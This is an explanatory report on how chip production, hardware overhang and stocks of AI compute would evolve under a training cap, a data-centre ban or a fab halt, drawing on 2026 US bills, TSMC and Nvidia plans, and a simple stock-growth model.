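# Chip supply during an AI compute moratorium: hardware overhang and controls on chipmaking equipment

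## What would a compute moratorium stop, and what would it leave running?

A compute moratorium, often called a pause, is a binding halt or cap on the computing power that developers may use to train artificial intelligence models. People measure this computing power, or compute, in arithmetic operations or by counting chips of a standard type. Calls for a pause go back to at least 2023, and in 2026 members of the United States Congress introduced two bills that would take partial steps toward one. Such rules mostly govern what developers do with chips, and a rule addressed to developers need not affect the other companies that make the chips.

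Training creates or changes a model. A developer repeatedly feeds it data, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, usually on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The two mostly share hardware. The AI researcher David Krueger pointed out in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that current AI chips can train or run any model. An owner barred from training can therefore still lawfully use them for inference.

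Two quantities matter for what follows. The stock is all the AI chips in working order at a given time, and the flow is the number that the industry produces each year. Over the length of a pause,

stock at the end = stock at the start + chips produced meanwhile − chips that fail or go out of use.

A cap on training changes none of the terms on the right, at least not directly. It changes how much of the stock developers may use for one purpose. The result is a hardware overhang: the gap between the compute developers are using for training and the larger amount they could use at once if the rules allowed it. (Some writers use the phrase more widely, for any hardware that a future algorithm could suddenly exploit.)

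Suppose, for illustration, that developers have 10 units of compute and use 4 for training and 6 for running finished models. A moratorium then cuts training to 1 unit. On the first day, the overhang is 3 units if developers would only return to their earlier level of training, and 9 if they would shut down every inference service to train. If fabs add 5 units a year for two years and no chips are retired, the stock grows to 20 units. Training still uses 1, so the upper figure rises to 19. Of those 19 units, 9 result from the moratorium itself and would exist even if every chip factory had closed the day it began. The other 10 were manufactured during the pause.

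Because the definition includes the words "at once", a chip in a warehouse with no building, power supply or network ready for it adds to the overhang only after someone installs it.

### One chip's route to a training run

Analysts commonly measure other AI chips against Nvidia's H100 processor, hence the unit "H100-equivalent". Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no factories. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes it in a fab, a factory that builds chips on silicon wafers.

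The chain begins a step earlier, with the machines inside the fab. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. For the finest layers, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Coarser layers need only the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion method, which can also make fairly advanced chips if a fab patterns the same layer several times, at higher cost. After each exposure, other tools etch the wafer, deposit new material and polish it, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The process takes about three months. A finished wafer holds about sixty H100 processors, some of which will not work.

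Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in their own fabs, stacking thin memory chips and wiring them together vertically. Advanced packaging then joins the memory to the processor. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, sets the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a slab of silicon that carries the wiring between them. A server maker mounts these packages, typically eight H100s to a machine, alongside ordinary processors and networking gear. Before a developer can start a training run, an operator must install the servers in a data centre with enough electricity, cooling and fast connections to make thousands of chips work as one.

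The chip supply chain is slow, and its early stages are not specific to AI. A chip used in a training run today was a blank wafer many months ago, and the lithography machine that printed it may have been in the fab for years. The same machine can print phone processors. A rule on training runs therefore takes effect immediately and can target AI quite precisely, while a rule on lithography machines takes longer to work and also affects people who have nothing to do with AI.

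### Where a moratorium can act

| Rule | What it stops | What continues earlier in the chain | What continues later in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Runs above a set size | Equipment sales, chip production, data-centre construction | Inference with finished models |
| Ban on building data centres | Installation of new capacity | Equipment sales, chip production | Training and inference in existing centres |
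| Halt to chip production | New AI chips | Equipment sales, unless the rule covers them too | Installation and use of every chip already made |
| Halt to equipment sales | New machines for fabs | The equipment makers' own research | Production on machines already in place, and everything after it |

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute catalogued interventions along most of this chain and graded how ready the technology for each one is. They saw no technical hurdle to defining a compute threshold or to shutting a fab in a way that outsiders can confirm, such as through satellite images and electricity use. They gave a lower grade, "medium", to restricting equipment and materials, and to inspecting a working fab to check that it makes only permitted chips or only a permitted number.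 Confirming that a fab is shut is easier than confirming what it makes, but the grades cover only technology, and a government might find a shutdown much harder to agree to than inspections.

Their paper also sets out a plan for a worldwide moratorium on chip production. The plan is based on the idea that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. There are only dozens of cutting-edge fabs, and they are expensive, large and fragile, so rival states could check on one another without the intrusive inspections that other agreements would need. Barnett and colleagues think controlling existing chips would also help, but may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades.

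The argument for leaving existing hardware uncontrolled holds only if the stock on the day production stops is too small to do the damage. The same paper cites an expectation that AI compute would grow tenfold in two years, and it accepts that the plan depends on how soon governments enact it. A halt in 2027 would leave developers with much more hardware than a halt in 2025 would have, and the argument would be correspondingly weaker.

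A halt to equipment sales has the least effect in the short run. Fabs can keep making chips with the machines they already have, known as the installed base, so the halt limits growth in chip output but doesn't reduce current output. Cutting off materials would affect current output sooner, because a fab uses up silicon wafers every day, while a lithography machine lasts for years.

### What real proposals leave fabs free to do

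In March 2023 the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 1,000 technology executives, scientists and researchers signed it, and the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Senate, quote it at length. No government imposed a moratorium, and the laboratories carried on. The request covered only training, so even if everyone had complied, chip factories could have run at full capacity throughout the pause. The letter also set no numerical threshold for "more powerful", so anyone enforcing it would first have had to decide what the phrase meant.

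The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently prohibit superintelligence, roughly meaning AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

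A training run at the threshold of 10^25 operations would take one H100 about 800 years. The chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the work comes to 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Ten thousand H100s would finish it in a month, and a hundred thousand in three days. Because the threshold limits the size of a run but not the size of the cluster, it would allow a company with a hundred thousand chips to complete more than a hundred runs a year just under the limit. The bill's other prohibitions, on specific dangerous capabilities, might rule out some of those runs.

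Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, mentions export controls among the policies for preventing superintelligence abroad. Such controls could change where chips go, but the summary has no item on how many chips a fab may make or how many machines it may buy. Unless the full text contains such a limit, fabs could keep producing and expanding throughout the pause. The pause has no fixed length, so chips could accumulate for three years if the department took that long to staff.

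The data-centre bill, S. 4214, which Sanders introduced in March 2026, would forbid anyone to begin or continue building or upgrading an AI data centre. It covers any site used for developing or operating AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. The freeze would last until Congress has passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers and protect communities near data centres, and one of those laws expressly ends the freeze. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts equipment and server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old racks with newer ones would probably qualify.

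The U.S. Senate bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for use in AI data centres, or for training or deploying models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Together, the two provisions would keep newly made chips out of American data centres and, for AI purposes, out of most foreign ones that American exporters supply. Chipmakers would lose orders, but neither provision limits production. It is also unclear how far the export ban would reach. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in a third country never passes through the United States, so the ban would cover it only as far as American export law covers foreign-made goods. The bill takes its definitions of export and re-export from an existing statute and adds nothing on that point. Chipmaking tools appear to fall outside the bill altogether, because they are shipped to fabs rather than AI data centres.

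S. 4214 would also let developers keep training models of any size in the data centres they already have. It would restrict only the growth of compute within one country. Krueger considers a moratorium on new data centres insufficient to stop AI development, and wants governments to halt production of chips that can train models and to make chips that run only approved models.

Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no action on S. 4214 by the end of August after its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. The House version, H.R. 9442, went to two committees in June. The superintelligence bill was also still in committee that autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders intends to revive the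 superintelligence bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers by then, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation would take.

A rule that applies late in the supply chain lets every earlier step continue. Under a cap on training, ASML can still ship machines, fabs can still process wafers and buy more equipment, and operators can still build data centres and fill them with chips that run existing models and could train new ones as soon as the law changed. Even if no developer ever exceeded the cap, the amount of compute it keeps out of training would still grow every month.

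## Why would chip production keep growing during a pause?

A cap on training leaves chipmakers free to expand, but they will do so only if it is still profitable. Profitability hardly affects growth in the first year or two, because companies decided on most of that growth before the pause began. Later growth depends on demand from other buyers.

### Fabs already under construction

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, has estimated how long a developer must wait for more compute. Larger purchases take longer because they depend on slower parts of the supply chain.

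| Way of getting more compute | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade an existing fab | $30 billion | About 2 years |
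| Build a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The middle column shows the scale at which each step becomes the main obstacle, so $300 billion is not the price of a fab. An upgrade takes about two years because chipmaking machines, largely from ASML, arrive 12 to 18 months after the order, and the fab must then install them and reduce the share of faulty chips.

The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gives two to three years for a new fab. Epoch's estimate is longer because it adds time for permits and other preparation to a similar construction time of two and a half to three years. It runs from when investors can credibly commit the money to somewhere between the first chips and full output. A company that already has land and permits beside a working fab can probably expect something close to Wei's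 figure, while a new American site may take closer to Epoch's. Wei also gave a figure of more than five years in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), but that included developing the manufacturing technology itself.

The dates below show how much new output TSMC already has on the way. Wei gave them on investor calls in April and October 2026, recorded in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and in a Chinese transcript by 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*. Labels such as "3-nanometre" name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations.

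| New capacity | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| 3-nanometre fab in Arizona | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| 3-nanometre fab in Japan | On schedule | 2028 |
| A14, the generation after 2-nanometre | Capacity in preparation, trial production due in 2027 | 2028 |

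If a pause began in January 2027, all of this capacity would still be due to start production within two years. TSMC announced the extra Tainan fab only 15 to 20 months before production, which is less than Wei's two years. It may have started preparing earlier, and it is expanding an existing site and using a process it has run since 2022. Given Epoch's delivery times for machines, TSMC must already have ordered much of the equipment for early 2028 or be about to order it.

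TSMC was building nearly 20 fabs in October, some of them for packaging. It used to build four or five at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

TSMC can't recover money it has already spent, so in deciding whether to finish a fab, it would compare only the remaining cost with the revenue still to come. That favours finishing the Arizona fab, which already has its building and some of its machines. A fab that is still a bare plot is easier to cancel, particularly since the machines cost more than the building. The new capacity due in 2027 therefore looks close to certain, and the capacity due in 2028 looks likely but less certain.

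### Orders and buyers

Chip designers have also committed to purchases years ahead. Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments stood at $390 billion on 25 October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Most of the increase came from long-term memory contracts. About 70 per cent of the total is due by the end of January 2028. Nvidia is also paying for its suppliers to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) describes agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and billions more for its competitor SPIL.

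A purchase commitment is weaker than a prepayment. A supplier that has already been paid has a strong reason to finish the order, but a buyer bound only by contract may try to renegotiate, and a new law might give it grounds to. Carmakers, for example, cancelled large numbers of chip orders at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nvidia would still have to negotiate an exit from these contracts, and its suppliers would keep producing until it did.

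Chip buyers would still have a reason to take delivery during a pause, because they need chips for inference, or running finished models. The Economist reported that the weekly volume of text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March 2026. Anthropic restricted use of its models at busy hours, and OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for more profitable products. All of that demand was for finished models, which a training cap would still allow companies to run.

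Demand from outside the frontier laboratories is harder to measure. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter. Customers other than the largest cloud companies accounted for $47.5 billion of that, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Some of those customers rent their chips to frontier laboratories, so the $47.5 billion overstates demand from outside them.

Phone and computer makers could use some of the fab capacity that AI companies no longer filled. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that AI companies obtained much of their capacity by outbidding these manufacturers. It cites forecasts that expensive memory would shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. If AI orders weakened, those industries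 would want their production slots back. Phone processors add nothing to the hardware overhang, but making them would keep fabs staffed and in working order, ready to return to AI chips later.

### Better chips, subsidies and early buying

Chip output can also grow without new buildings. TSMC is converting machines in Taiwan from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production, and it plans to close two old fabs and reuse their space for advanced chips. Each wafer from its newest lines also carries more computing power. Wei expects A14 to fit almost 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area than the 2-nanometre generation, and to run 10 to 15 per cent faster for the same power. Together, these gains would give about a third more computing power per wafer, if a chip design could use both in full. So even if fabs made the same number of wafers every year, the amount of computing power they added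 annually would rise over time.

Memory supply could limit growth in AI chip production even while processors improve, because memory companies mostly need new fabs to increase output. CNAS notes that manufacturers have made little progress over the past decade in fitting more memory into the same space, while each generation of AI chips carries more high-bandwidth memory.

Governments subsidize fabs for reasons that a training cap wouldn't change. They would probably want domestic fabs even without frontier AI, because in 2021 the car industry lost an estimated $210 billion to a shortage of chips worth a few dollars each. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, and Wei credited support from federal, state and city governments as well as from American customers. But he told analysts that the Arizona schedule "will depend on the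 market situation", so in a weak market subsidies would probably affect where TSMC builds more than how much it builds.

Developers might also buy chips because they expect the pause to end. A developer that orders only after the law changes will wait half a year for chips, and one or two years more if it needs a new data centre, while a competitor that bought earlier could start training immediately. Each developer therefore has a reason to buy early, even if all of them would save money by waiting. Chips bought early become outdated, but holding them costs much less if they earn money from inference in the meantime.

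There is less evidence that early buying would keep production growing than there is for fab construction or signed orders, because there has never been a binding pause on compute. The nearest parallel is the chip shortage after the pandemic, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure their supply. A pause with a fixed end date would encourage early buying more than one that might last indefinitely, because buyers could schedule deliveries for the month the pause ends.

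### Would a training ban idle the fabs?

In 2024 and 2025 the most common limit on new AI capacity was electricity for data centres. CNAS found that by May 2026 the limit had become chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had said in November 2025 that demand for the company's advanced production was roughly three times what it could supply. Use of its 3-nanometre lines, which make the most advanced AI chips, rose from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to around or above 100 per cent by the end of the year, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, as well as all the output of an Arizona fab that TSMC had not yet started building. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

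The shortage resulted from years of cautious investment. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. In 2026 the five largest cloud companies planned to spend 190 per cent more than in 2024, but The Economist found that about 50 of the largest hardware suppliers had still raised their spending by only 45 per cent.

TSMC has since become more willing to invest. It began 2026 with a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion for buildings and equipment, and raised it in July to $60 billion to $64 billion. It kept that budget in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC expects to spend significantly more over 2026–2028 than over the previous three years, and analysts on average forecast $75 billion for 2027.

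If demand really is three times supply, a ban that removed half of that demand would still leave TSMC with orders for one and a half times its output, so its fabs would stay full. Chip prices could also fall a long way before production became unprofitable. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of its products, so it could halve its prices and still cover that cost.

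But Wei himself distrusts the orders behind the threefold figure. In July he joked that every customer tells him the truth about its needs, but that all the truths together are "not a truth". Buyers who expect to get only part of their order tend to ask for more. Some of these orders might be withdrawn once a ban ended the competition for chips.

A training cap would also immediately increase the supply of chips for inference. In the example from the previous section, cutting training from 4 units to 1 frees 3 units, which would raise inference capacity by half and equal about seven months of chip production. So existing fabs would probably stay busy early in a pause, but we can infer little from this about whether anyone would pay for new ones.

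### How a pause could shrink investment

Companies buy chips today partly because they expect better models to create new uses for them. Wei attributes much of the recent growth to a shift from chatbots to AI agents, which carry out longer tasks and use far more computing power. If models stopped improving, the next shift might never come. Meanwhile, competitors could catch up with existing models and push down the price of using them. Investors would then expect lower returns on every data centre, and lenders would ask for more interest. Higher interest would matter because Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had together borrowed more than $100 billion by late April 2026.

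Chip output is especially sensitive to such a change because most new chips expand the stock rather than replace worn-out ones. In the same example, fabs add 5 units a year to a stock of 10, and suppose chips last five years. If owners want only to keep the stock at 10, they need 2 new units a year, so production falls by 60 per cent even though no working chips are switched off. Economists call this the accelerator effect. The outcome depends on how much compute owners would want during a pause. If they wanted 20 units for inference alone, fabs could run at full capacity for more than three years before the stock reached that level.

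According to Epoch, investors could in principle fund a thousandfold increase in compute at once, but the returns are too uncertain. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, he met mostly disbelief. Epoch expects investors to proceed in roughly tenfold steps, waiting to see what the products of each step earn before funding the next. Each step also adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but with longer lead times Epoch put it at around 2035.

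Any expansion that investors had already paid for would go ahead during a pause. Investors would wait for evidence from new models before funding the next expansion, but no new frontier models would appear. Epoch's lead times therefore suggest that chip production would keep growing in the early years of a pause, while its account of investors suggests that growth would then slow sharply.

Chipmakers have their own reasons to cut spending quickly. Memory manufacturers have repeatedly expanded in good years and gone bankrupt in bad ones, and the number of significant producers has fallen from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's Wei has called careless expansion for AI a potential "big disaster". A company with that outlook might halt new projects as soon as a pause looked likely.

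### The market fall of November 2026

The stock market fall on 5 November 2026, two days after the American midterm elections, gave a rough indication of how investors would react to a pause. Shares lost about $3 trillion in value that day, and chip and AI companies led the losses (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). A fund that tracks semiconductor shares lost 12 per cent, its worst day since March 2020, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, fell more than 10 per cent (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session*).

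The common explanation was that the Democratic victory would slow the building of data centres. Some of the winners had campaigned for that. Al Mayadeen English's *AI Stock Crash Wipes $3.2trln off Wall Street in One Day* (2026) lists a senator-elect from Michigan who wanted a "full-on pause" in frontier AI and another from South Carolina who had proposed a two-year ban on new data centres. If so, even the prospect of restrictions lowers what investors will pay for chip companies, as the case for falling investment predicts.

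Mark MacCarthy and David Klaus (2026) reject that reading in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. They blame overinvestment, and point out that AI shares had been falling before the vote. On 14 October the research firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it over the same period. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 17 per cent soon afterwards. The day before the election, *The AI Selloff Meets Election Day* (Remsburg, 2026) described a brutal week for AI. IBTimes UK also cites rising interest rates, worries about debt and a weak forecast from the chip designer Qualcomm.

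The timing does not settle the dispute. The wider market rose strongly the day after the election, which is odd if the result was bad news. But Nvidia fell 3.2 per cent that day, according to CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks*, so investors may have seen a problem for chips in particular from the start. Most likely, doubts about returns had already made AI shares fragile, and the election gave their owners another reason to sell.

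If fear of regulation caused the fall, a real pause would probably cut investment in chip production. If investors had instead concluded that the industry was overbuilding, investment might shrink even without a pause, and chip production would be growing more slowly when a pause began than the October plans suggest.

A fall in share prices would also affect some companies sooner than others. TSMC ended September with $126 billion in cash and securities, and it spent less than half of that quarter's operating cash flow on buildings and equipment. It can finish its fabs without raising money from the stock market. Companies such as CoreWeave depend much more on borrowing, so a lasting fall in share prices would probably affect TSMC by reducing its customers' orders.

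The figures published after the fall show no cut so far. On 17 November Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for its next quarter, about 12 per cent more than in the previous one. The forecast quarter is a week longer than usual, so the growth per week is nearer 4 per cent. Most of the chips were also probably ordered well before the election. TSMC's October plans predate the fall too. Its 2027 budget will be a better test, and should come in January if the company keeps to this year's timetable.

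### Chips displaced by a data-centre ban

Unlike a cap on training, a ban on building data centres removes the places where new chips would be installed. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41 per cent of planned American capacity is in states that back a pause. What happens to the chips meant for those sites depends partly on how far along their production is.

If TSMC has not yet started the wafers, Nvidia can ask it to make different chips. Nvidia did this in March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules stalled its sales of H200 chips to China. It moved the TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips, which American companies were waiting for, and according to CNAS the fabs lost no work. Under a national ban on new data centres, Nvidia might have no comparable group of buyers.

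Finished chips can be stored, but they lose value as newer models appear, though perhaps less than usual in a shortage. The price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose by around 30 per cent in the five months to April 2026. TSMC tries to prevent such stockpiles by checking the progress of customers' data centres, including their power supply and racks. If a ban were widespread, TSMC would probably reduce its production plans before warehouses filled up.

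Resale would be more attractive while other operators had space for more chips. In April an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told The Economist that there were not enough chips to fill the data centres then being built. If only some states banned construction, displaced chips could go to data centres elsewhere in the country, and the ban would do little to slow the growth of the national stock. A federal ban would gradually remove this option as operators filled the space they already had. S. 4214, the Senate bill for such a ban, would probably remove it sooner by also forbidding upgrades to existing centres.

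Installation abroad takes longer if the foreign site has no spare power or cooling, and American export law may forbid it. CNAS wants the United States to export chips to allies because American companies need more data-centre capacity than they can find at home. The export ban in S. 4214 would work against such exports.

Some contracts would leave the loss unclear for years. Nvidia has guaranteed financing for a nine-building campus in Ohio that OpenAI is to lease for 20 years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). Each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, and Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its 2029 fiscal year. A ban that stopped construction would keep those guarantees from taking effect, but it would not by itself cancel Nvidia's agreements to buy memory and chips from its suppliers in the meantime.

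## How much computing power would build up?

Over a three-year pause, the world's stock of AI chips could shrink by almost half or grow sixteenfold, depending mainly on what fabs do. Any such estimate needs a figure for the current stock, and the one the press quotes most often is easy to misread.

### The stock in 2026

The New York Times reported in July 2026 that data centres held about 20 million AI chips, and projected that the number would double roughly every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028 (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*). It credited the first figure to Epoch AI, whose own estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is 20 million H100-equivalents and covers everything sold by the end of 2025. The newspaper probably dropped the unit, and by July the figure was half a year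 old.

The number of chips can differ a lot from the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. In the first quarter of 2024, Epoch counted about 416,000 of Google's TPU v5e chips as 83,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth of an H100 each. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped roughly 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, or about two and a half H100s each. The number of chips Broadcom shipped had risen by 65 per cent in one quarter, while their total computing power had doubled.

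The nine-month doubling time is based on chip sales. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of computing power can grow faster or slower than quarterly sales, but lately the two have grown at nearly the same rate, as the figures below show.

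| What Epoch AI measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing power of all chips sold to date | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6× | Just under 9 months |
| The same, in an older estimate | Since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Capacity of all chips sold to date to run AI agents | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5½ months |
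| Computing power of the largest data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

The older estimate is higher because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold from a small base. Epoch AI sees hints that growth is still slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Its data end before Nvidia recorded sales of its new Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware has since reported $20 billion in Rubin sales for the quarter to October.

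Epoch's estimates imply that companies had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6 times a year makes that about 31 million by mid-2026, and a pause that began in January 2027 would start with about 50 million. Most of the estimates in Epoch's database could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Some of the chips would also not yet be installed when the pause began. Epoch thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 were running, because a chip takes perhaps one or two quarters to go from sale to use.

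H100-equivalents may also understate how useful the newer chips are. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, used an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200, a much bigger lead than it has in peak operations. When Epoch tested the GB300 on a real model, it delivered about half of what the index predicted. Epoch also expects growth to slow, because the next platform is only about a 2.2-fold improvement on the GB300. Still, the stock's capacity to run agents has been growing considerably faster than the H100-equivalent count.

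### A model of the stock

Written as a rate of change, the stock equation given earlier becomes

dS/dt = P − δS,

where S is the stock, P is yearly production and δ (delta) is the share of the stock that owners retire each year. Suppose that the stock is doubling every nine months when a three-year pause begins, and that δ is 0.2, so that a chip lasts five years on average.

Doubling every nine months means a continuous growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.75, or 0.924 a year. Fabs must also replace the chips that owners retire, so starting production is 0.924 + 0.2 = 1.124 times the stock per year. Three simple cases follow:

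- If growth continues, three years contain four doublings, and the stock reaches 2⁴ = 16 times its starting size.
- If production stays at its starting rate, the stock moves towards 1.124 ÷ 0.2 = 5.62 times its starting size, the level at which retirements would cancel out production. After three years it has reached 5.62 − 4.62 × e^(−0.6), or about 3.1 times.
- If production stops, only retirement is left, and the stock falls to e^(−0.6), or about 0.55 times.

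With a starting stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, those multiples give 800 million, about 155 million and about 27 million. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The first case depends heavily on the doubling time. Doubling every 12 months would give 8 times the starting stock, and the older estimate of seven months would give 35 times.

A policy that only stops chip output from growing would still let the stock of computing power triple, because fabs now make more computing power each year than all the world's working chips provide.

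The next table varies δ and adds two cases between continued growth and a complete freeze. In the first, production grows for a year and then levels off, roughly as the last section's evidence on fabs and investment suggests. In the second, buyers spend the same amount on chips every year, but each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing power than the year before, the historical rate according to Epoch.

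| Production during a three-year pause | Stock at the end, δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 16× | 16× | 16× |
| Grows for one year, then stays constant | 6.7× | 6.4× | 6.0× |
| Constant spending on improving chips | 4.9× | 4.6× | 4.3× |
| Constant | 3.4× | 3.1× | 2.8× |
| Stops | 0.74× | 0.55× | 0.41× |

The first row has the same value throughout because it assumes the stock doubles every nine months, however many chips fabs must make to achieve that. In the other rows, production matters far more than retirement unless production stops altogether.

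Sixteenfold growth would be hard to pay for. Epoch estimates that capital spending on AI will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. If total spending grew at that pace for three more years, it would reach about $5 trillion a year. Epoch sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing quickly after 2026, even without a pause.

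Electricity is another obstacle. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and, on Epoch's estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each. Two years earlier, each needed about 2 kilowatts. If efficiency kept improving at that pace, 800 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 would draw about 280 gigawatts before cooling, more than half of current average US electricity use. Operators would struggle to connect that many chips in three years. The 16-fold figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit, and roughly four to seven times seems more plausible for a pause that doesn't restrict fabs.

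### How long chips last

Epoch does not subtract retired chips from its count. It notes in its database that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still working. The rise in H100 rental prices in early 2026 also suggests that older chips are staying in use, because owners have little reason to scrap a chip they can rent out at a rising price.

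While production is growing quickly, the retirement of old chips hardly affects total computing power. Epoch found that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, because Nvidia has sold so many newer ones since. If every chip lasted exactly five years and the stock kept doubling every nine months, retired chips would make up only about 1 per cent of all the computing power ever sold.

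The length of a chip's life matters much more if production stops, and here the model's constant δ is misleading. It assumes that a chip installed last month is as likely to go out of use as one installed four years ago. But with a nine-month doubling time, about 84 per cent of all the computing power ever sold is less than two years old. Suppose again that every chip lasts exactly five years, the same average life as δ = 0.2 implies. A three-year halt would then remove only the chips that were already more than two years old when it began, leaving about 85 per cent of the stock instead of the model's 55 per cent. If every chip lasted exactly four years, about 62 per cent would remain.

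Owners also choose when to retire chips. In normal times they may unplug a working chip to free its power supply for a better one, but during a production halt there would be no better one to install. They would probably run old chips until they failed and salvage parts from the ones that did, so 0.55 is probably too low for a three-year halt. In a longer halt, the constant-rate model would eventually give too high a figure if every chip lasted exactly five years, because no chips would be left after five years and the model still leaves 37 per cent.

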